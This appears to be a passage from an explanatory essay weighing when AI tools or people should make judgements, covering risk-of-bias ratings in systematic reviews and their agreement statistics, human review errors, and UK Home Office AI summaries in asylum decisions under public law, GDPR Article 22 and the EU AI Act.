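Some of these judgements can be tested fairly. An investigator's office could take closed cases in which a participant later explained the code words, hide the explanation, and see whether investigators or models identify more of the coded emails. An asylum claimant's credibility is much harder to test. If the Home Office refuses a claim and sends the claimant home, officials may never learn whether the story was true. Researchers can then measure only whether a model agrees with people's judgements.

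### Risk of bias as a measured case

Researchers have more often measured systematic reviewers' judgement of each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting have distorted the result. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* tested GPT-4o on this task with data from 12 Cochrane reviews of drug treatments. The model's accuracy was 0.873 on random sequence generation (whether a trial assigned patients to treatments by a properly random method), but only 0.418 on selective reporting (whether the researchers left out some of their results). Cochrane's original scale has three ratings (low, high and unclear), so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

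GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better on both questions. But part of the gap probably comes from where the evidence is. A paper often describes its randomisation method in a sentence. To detect selective reporting, a reviewer usually has to compare the paper with the trial's protocol or its entry in a public register. If the register lists pain after 12 weeks as the main outcome and the paper reports only pain after four weeks, neither a model nor a person could discover the change from the paper alone.

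The otto-SR workflow did much better. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports agreement of 0.98 on RoB 2, Cochrane's newer scale for randomised trials, 0.95 on a scale for observational studies and 0.74 on one for studies of diagnostic tests. The two sets of results differ in more than the software:

| | GPT-4o | otto-SR |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers scored | Separate questions about each trial | Ratings on three scales, for 345 studies |
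| Measure | Share of ratings that were correct | Gwet's AC2, which adjusts agreement for chance |
| Reference standard | Data from Cochrane reviews | The original reviewers' ratings after blind adjudication |

Changing only the reference standard can noticeably change a score. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' RoB 2 ratings with two sets of human ratings. Average accuracy over six domains was 65.2% against Cochrane reviews and 74.2% against the study's own reviewers. Adjudication may have similarly helped otto-SR by correcting slips that would otherwise have counted against it.

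Gwet's measure can also give a high score to a tool with no ability to find bias. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible ratings it is

agreement = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*), where *C* = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

*A* is the observed agreement and *p* is the average share of studies that the two raters put in one of the categories. Suppose adjudicators rate 90 of 100 trials as low risk and 10 as high risk, and a tool rates all 100 as low. Then *A* is 0.90, *p* is 0.95 and *C* is 0.095, so the score is 0.89, although the tool has missed every high-risk trial. Cohen's kappa would be zero. otto-SR may not have behaved this way, but to rule it out, readers need to know how many studies were high risk and how many of them otto-SR identified.

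In an earlier test, reported in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, two language models were right about 80% to 90% of the time on most questions, but their F1 scores were below 0.50 on both missing data and selective reporting. Accuracy can look high despite a low F1 score when few trials have the problem, just as it can when few emails are relevant.

Full agreement with experts would not prove a model's judgement sound, because the experts and the model may share a mistake or reach the same rating for different reasons. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing the reasoning by also scoring the models' answers to the smaller questions that lead to each RoB 2 rating, such as whether the allocation was random. These answers were right 83.2% of the time, more often than the ratings. If a rating depends on three of these answers and errors are independent, all three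 will be right 58% of the time.

Ratings of selective reporting can be checked against the register, which records what the researchers planned. This is a better standard than agreement. A team could mix trials whose main outcome changed between registration and publication with trials that kept to the plan, and give people and models both documents for each trial. If the model found more of the changes than people did, without raising more false alarms, performance would no longer be a reason to leave this rating to people.

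### How requiring a person can lower quality

Keeping people in charge has drawbacks too, because human judgement is often unreliable. *Evaluating the Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Risk of Bias Assessments* cites a 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues in which people using RoB 2 had low agreement. The Redgrave study showed that document reviewers disagree too, and the archivist's own judgements were not always consistent. People also get tired, and a claimant whose case goes to a strict official may lose when another with the same story would succeed before a more lenient one.

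Human review doesn't necessarily reduce a tool's errors either. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 emails as relevant or not and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer changes 100 of the labels, correcting 30 errors but spoiling 70 right answers, which leaves 90 errors instead of 50. With only two possible labels, review improves accuracy only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. The pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is a real risk, since people with AI did worse than AI alone on tasks where AI alone was better than people alone.

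The models were also faster, finishing each risk-of-bias assessment about 30 minutes sooner than reviewers in Huang and colleagues' study. Requiring human ratings in a review of 50 trials would add about 25 hours, which the team could otherwise spend looking for missing studies. On this view, requiring a person to make every judgement protects the profession more than the people who depend on its work.

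This argument is largely right for tasks like labelling and rating. If blind tests show that a tool does better than people and that their changes usually make its output worse, they should stop making those changes. An organisation can test this by having someone judge a sample of the disputed labels without knowing which came from the tool.

However, disagreement among people does not show that a machine is right. If the labels used to score a model are unreliable, its score is unreliable too. Models are not perfectly consistent either. In the 2024 test of two models, one gave the same rating on a second assessment only 84.0% of the time, and the other 87.3%.

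Human errors also tend to vary more from case to case than a model's. If a model treats a common expression for being detained as a routine visit to a police station, every claimant who uses the expression will be at the same disadvantage. A hundred officials would probably not all make that mistake, and their conflicting decisions might alert a manager to the problem. So a tool that makes fewer errors overall could still do more harm to one group, and its average accuracy would not show this.

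Finally, the argument shows only that a tool may be better than an official at predicting what an adjudicator would decide. It does not follow that nobody needs to answer for a refusal.

### What answering for a decision involves

Suppose a tool decides 1,000 asylum claims and gets 990 right, while officials would have got only 900 right. The tool would make fewer mistakes, but its accuracy gives no remedy to the people it wrongly refuses. To show that the decision was a mistake, they need to know the reasons for it, be able to respond, and reach someone with the power to change it.

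English public law already has duties that serve this purpose. As Open Rights Group's barristers explain, fairness can require a public body to hear the affected person, give them enough information and provide adequate reasons. Officials must consider the relevant evidence, and anyone with a statutory power to decide must generally use their own independent judgement. In asylum cases, courts expect officials to show in their reasoning that they properly considered every factor in the claimant's favour.

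An official who adopts a reason for a decision is committed to it, even though people sometimes invent reasons after making up their minds. A manager or lawyer can ask what evidence the official considered, and the official can reconsider when the claimant points out a mistake. A language model can also write reasons, perhaps better than a hurried official can, but if nobody adopts them, the claimant gets an explanation that no one is obliged to defend or withdraw.

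To answer properly for a result they sign, officials need the evidence, the time to read it and the authority to disagree with the tool. They cannot do so if they have ten minutes for a 50-page transcript, or if they need a manager's permission to depart from the tool's output.

Accountability does not require a person to do every step, though. The barristers accept that AI might usefully summarise a long, mostly unimportant correspondence for a busy judge managing a case. The parties can attend a hearing and point out anything the summary missed, which the judge could not have noticed alone. An asylum claimant who never sees the summary cannot correct it in this way.

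### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

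The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an organisation could have a machine do the work and a person approve the result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her credit score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information.

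The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case said a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, and the bank might not know enough to give one.

SCHUFA's score was an assessment of the woman that pointed towards an outcome. An asylum summary normally contains no score or recommendation, so an official could grant or refuse the claim after reading it. The ruling therefore does not show that every summary counts as an automated decision. It would be more relevant to a tool that rated claimants' credibility, especially if officials nearly always followed the rating.

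The ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU. British law has also replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Open Rights Group's barristers explain that these apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An official who reads the whole transcript and weighs it independently is clearly involved, but one who reads only the summary may not have enough evidence for their involvement to be meaningful.

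Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

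These duties do not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk uses was 2 August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", a July 2026 report in the *National Law Review*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that already have their own safety rules.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping authorities examine asylum claims and assess the reliability of evidence. However, a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The developer of a summariser might claim this exemption by arguing that an official still decides the case. Whether a summary is merely preparatory would then matter in the EU as well as in the UK, although the Act does not bind the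 Home Office.

Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. The trained physicians in Pakistan still did much worse when the AI's advice was wrong, so overseers' awareness of automation bias is weak evidence that oversight works. An organisation could plant errors and count how many its overseers catch.

### When a summary becomes part of the decision

The Home Office maintains that its asylum tools only assist. Norris told Parliament in November 2025 that they "do not, and cannot, replace any part" of the decision, and in April 2026 that AI "does not make decisions on Asylum applications". Bot Mutiny reports that a Home Office spokesperson repeated the point in October, saying the tools help with navigating interview records and policy information.

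In the legal opinion that Open Rights Group published in March 2026, the barristers accept that, as far as they know, officials use the tools as an aid and make the decisions themselves. They also accept that AI can be compatible with the ban on returning people to torture if there are suitable safeguards and an official makes the final decision. They disagree with the government about whether an aid can make a decision unlawful by affecting what the official knows.

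They argue that relying on an AI summary can undermine an official's decision. The official has a duty to consider the claimant's evidence, and having a tool process it is not enough. If the official reads the whole transcript properly, the summary creates no problem of this kind. If the official relies on the summary instead and it omits an important fact, the official has failed to consider relevant evidence. An invented fact could also undermine the decision.

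The barristers call these outcomes a "significant risk" because they do not know how officials work in practice. They are more definite that claimants have a right to know AI is being used in their case and to see the summary, and they think failing to tell claimants is probably unlawful. Illingworth points out that claimants are allowed to correct the interview record but not to see the summary of it.

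The opinion has limits. It is advice commissioned by a campaign group, not a court ruling, and it came out before the summary tool entered general use. The barristers assume the policy search tool gives no references, although the pilot evaluation shows it did. They also say they found no clear guidance requiring officials to read all the original material, but a month after publication, Norris stated that officials must do so.

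That requirement partly answers the objection, but it does not show that officials comply. The barristers want the software to make officials open the source material and to keep an audit trail of each step, though the trail could only confirm that an official opened a page, not that they took in its contents. Norris told Parliament that officials had received comprehensive training on policy search, but that policy search had no standard operating procedure.

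Officials who write their own notes after reading the evidence know roughly what they left out, but an official who opens an AI summary first doesn't know what it omits. The same tool also summarises thousands of interviews, so a recurring fault could affect many claims. These differences weaken a defence the Home Office could offer, that the summary is just another of the private notes officials have always made, which claimants have no general right to see. Norris said that the department releases no details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that introducing AI had not changed this.

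A summary is, in practice, part of the decision if changing it would change the decision with the same evidence. This can happen even if the official reads everything, because the summary may influence how they interpret an ambiguous answer. Similarly, the dermatology physicians sometimes gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

The Home Office could use closed cases to test whether the summaries influence decisions. Two groups of officials would receive the same transcripts, one with complete summaries and the other with summaries that omitted an important fact. If both groups reached the same decisions and mentioned the fact equally often, that would be good evidence that the summaries only assist. If the second group refused more claims, the summaries would be influencing decisions, whatever the official policy was. The test would need enough cases to distinguish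 the effect of the summaries from ordinary disagreement between officials.

Replacing the summary with an index could also reduce the problem. The barristers suggest one that lists, for example, which paragraphs of the transcript describe torture. An index fits the Home Office's description of the tools as help with navigation better than a summary does. It can still miss a paragraph, but the official has to read the claimant's own words to learn the details.

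### Four questions for allocating a task

An organisation can decide who should do a task by asking four questions.

If an error is hard to see, the organisation needs a separate way of finding it before it can rely on either a tool or a person. A wrong payment amount is easy to see beside the invoice, but no one will notice that triage discarded a relevant email until someone samples the discards.

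A person has to check the AI's output before any step that cannot be undone. An investigator can return to a wrongly discarded email while the case is open, but a company that mistakenly discloses a privileged email cannot make the other side forget it, and a later correction may not help a refugee whom the government has sent back to danger.

When a judgement needs context outside the file, the organisation can add the missing material and test the tool again, or give the task to someone who can find it. Using a more capable model on the same incomplete file will not solve the problem.

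**Who must answer for it?** If the result affects someone's rights, an identifiable person with access to the evidence should make the final decision and give the reasons, even if the answers to the other three questions are good.

Applied to tasks from the earlier examples, the questions give these results:

| Task | Error visible? | Reversible? | Outside context? | Who answers | Suggested allocation |
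|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank emails for reading | Only by sampling | Usually, while the case is open | Sometimes | Investigator | Tool, with blind samples of the discards |
| Copy payments into a spreadsheet | Yes, with pinpoint references; missing entries are harder to see | Yes | Rarely | Investigator | Tool, with a person checking important entries and gaps |
| Rate a trial's selective reporting | Only with the protocol or register | Until others rely on the review | Yes | Review's authors | Person with both documents, until a tool passes a test with them |
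| Release emails that may be privileged | Yes, before release | No | Often | Supervising lawyer | Tool sorts; a person reads doubtful emails and samples the rest before release |
| Conclude that the finance director knew of bribes | Partly | Difficult once charges follow | Yes | Investigator, then prosecutor | Person, using a tool to find evidence for and against |
| Refuse an asylum claim | Often not by the official alone | Perhaps not after removal | Yes | Home Office official | Person who has read the transcript |

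Which judgements should stay with people can change over time. A tool with access to trial registers might become better than people at assessing selective reporting, and the review's authors could then let it make the initial ratings. They would still be responsible for the published review.

The consequences of a mistake can also differ between two outcomes of the same task. The barristers suggest using AI only for straightforward claims in which the person clearly qualifies as a refugee. A mistaken grant does not send anyone back to danger, so such a system could save time where an error would harm the claimant least. But the public also has an interest in correct grants, and most of the grants that the Home Office's chief casework team examined in 2025 lacked enough evidence. An official would therefore have to take responsibility for these grants too, and check a random sample of the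 claims that the tool classed as straightforward.
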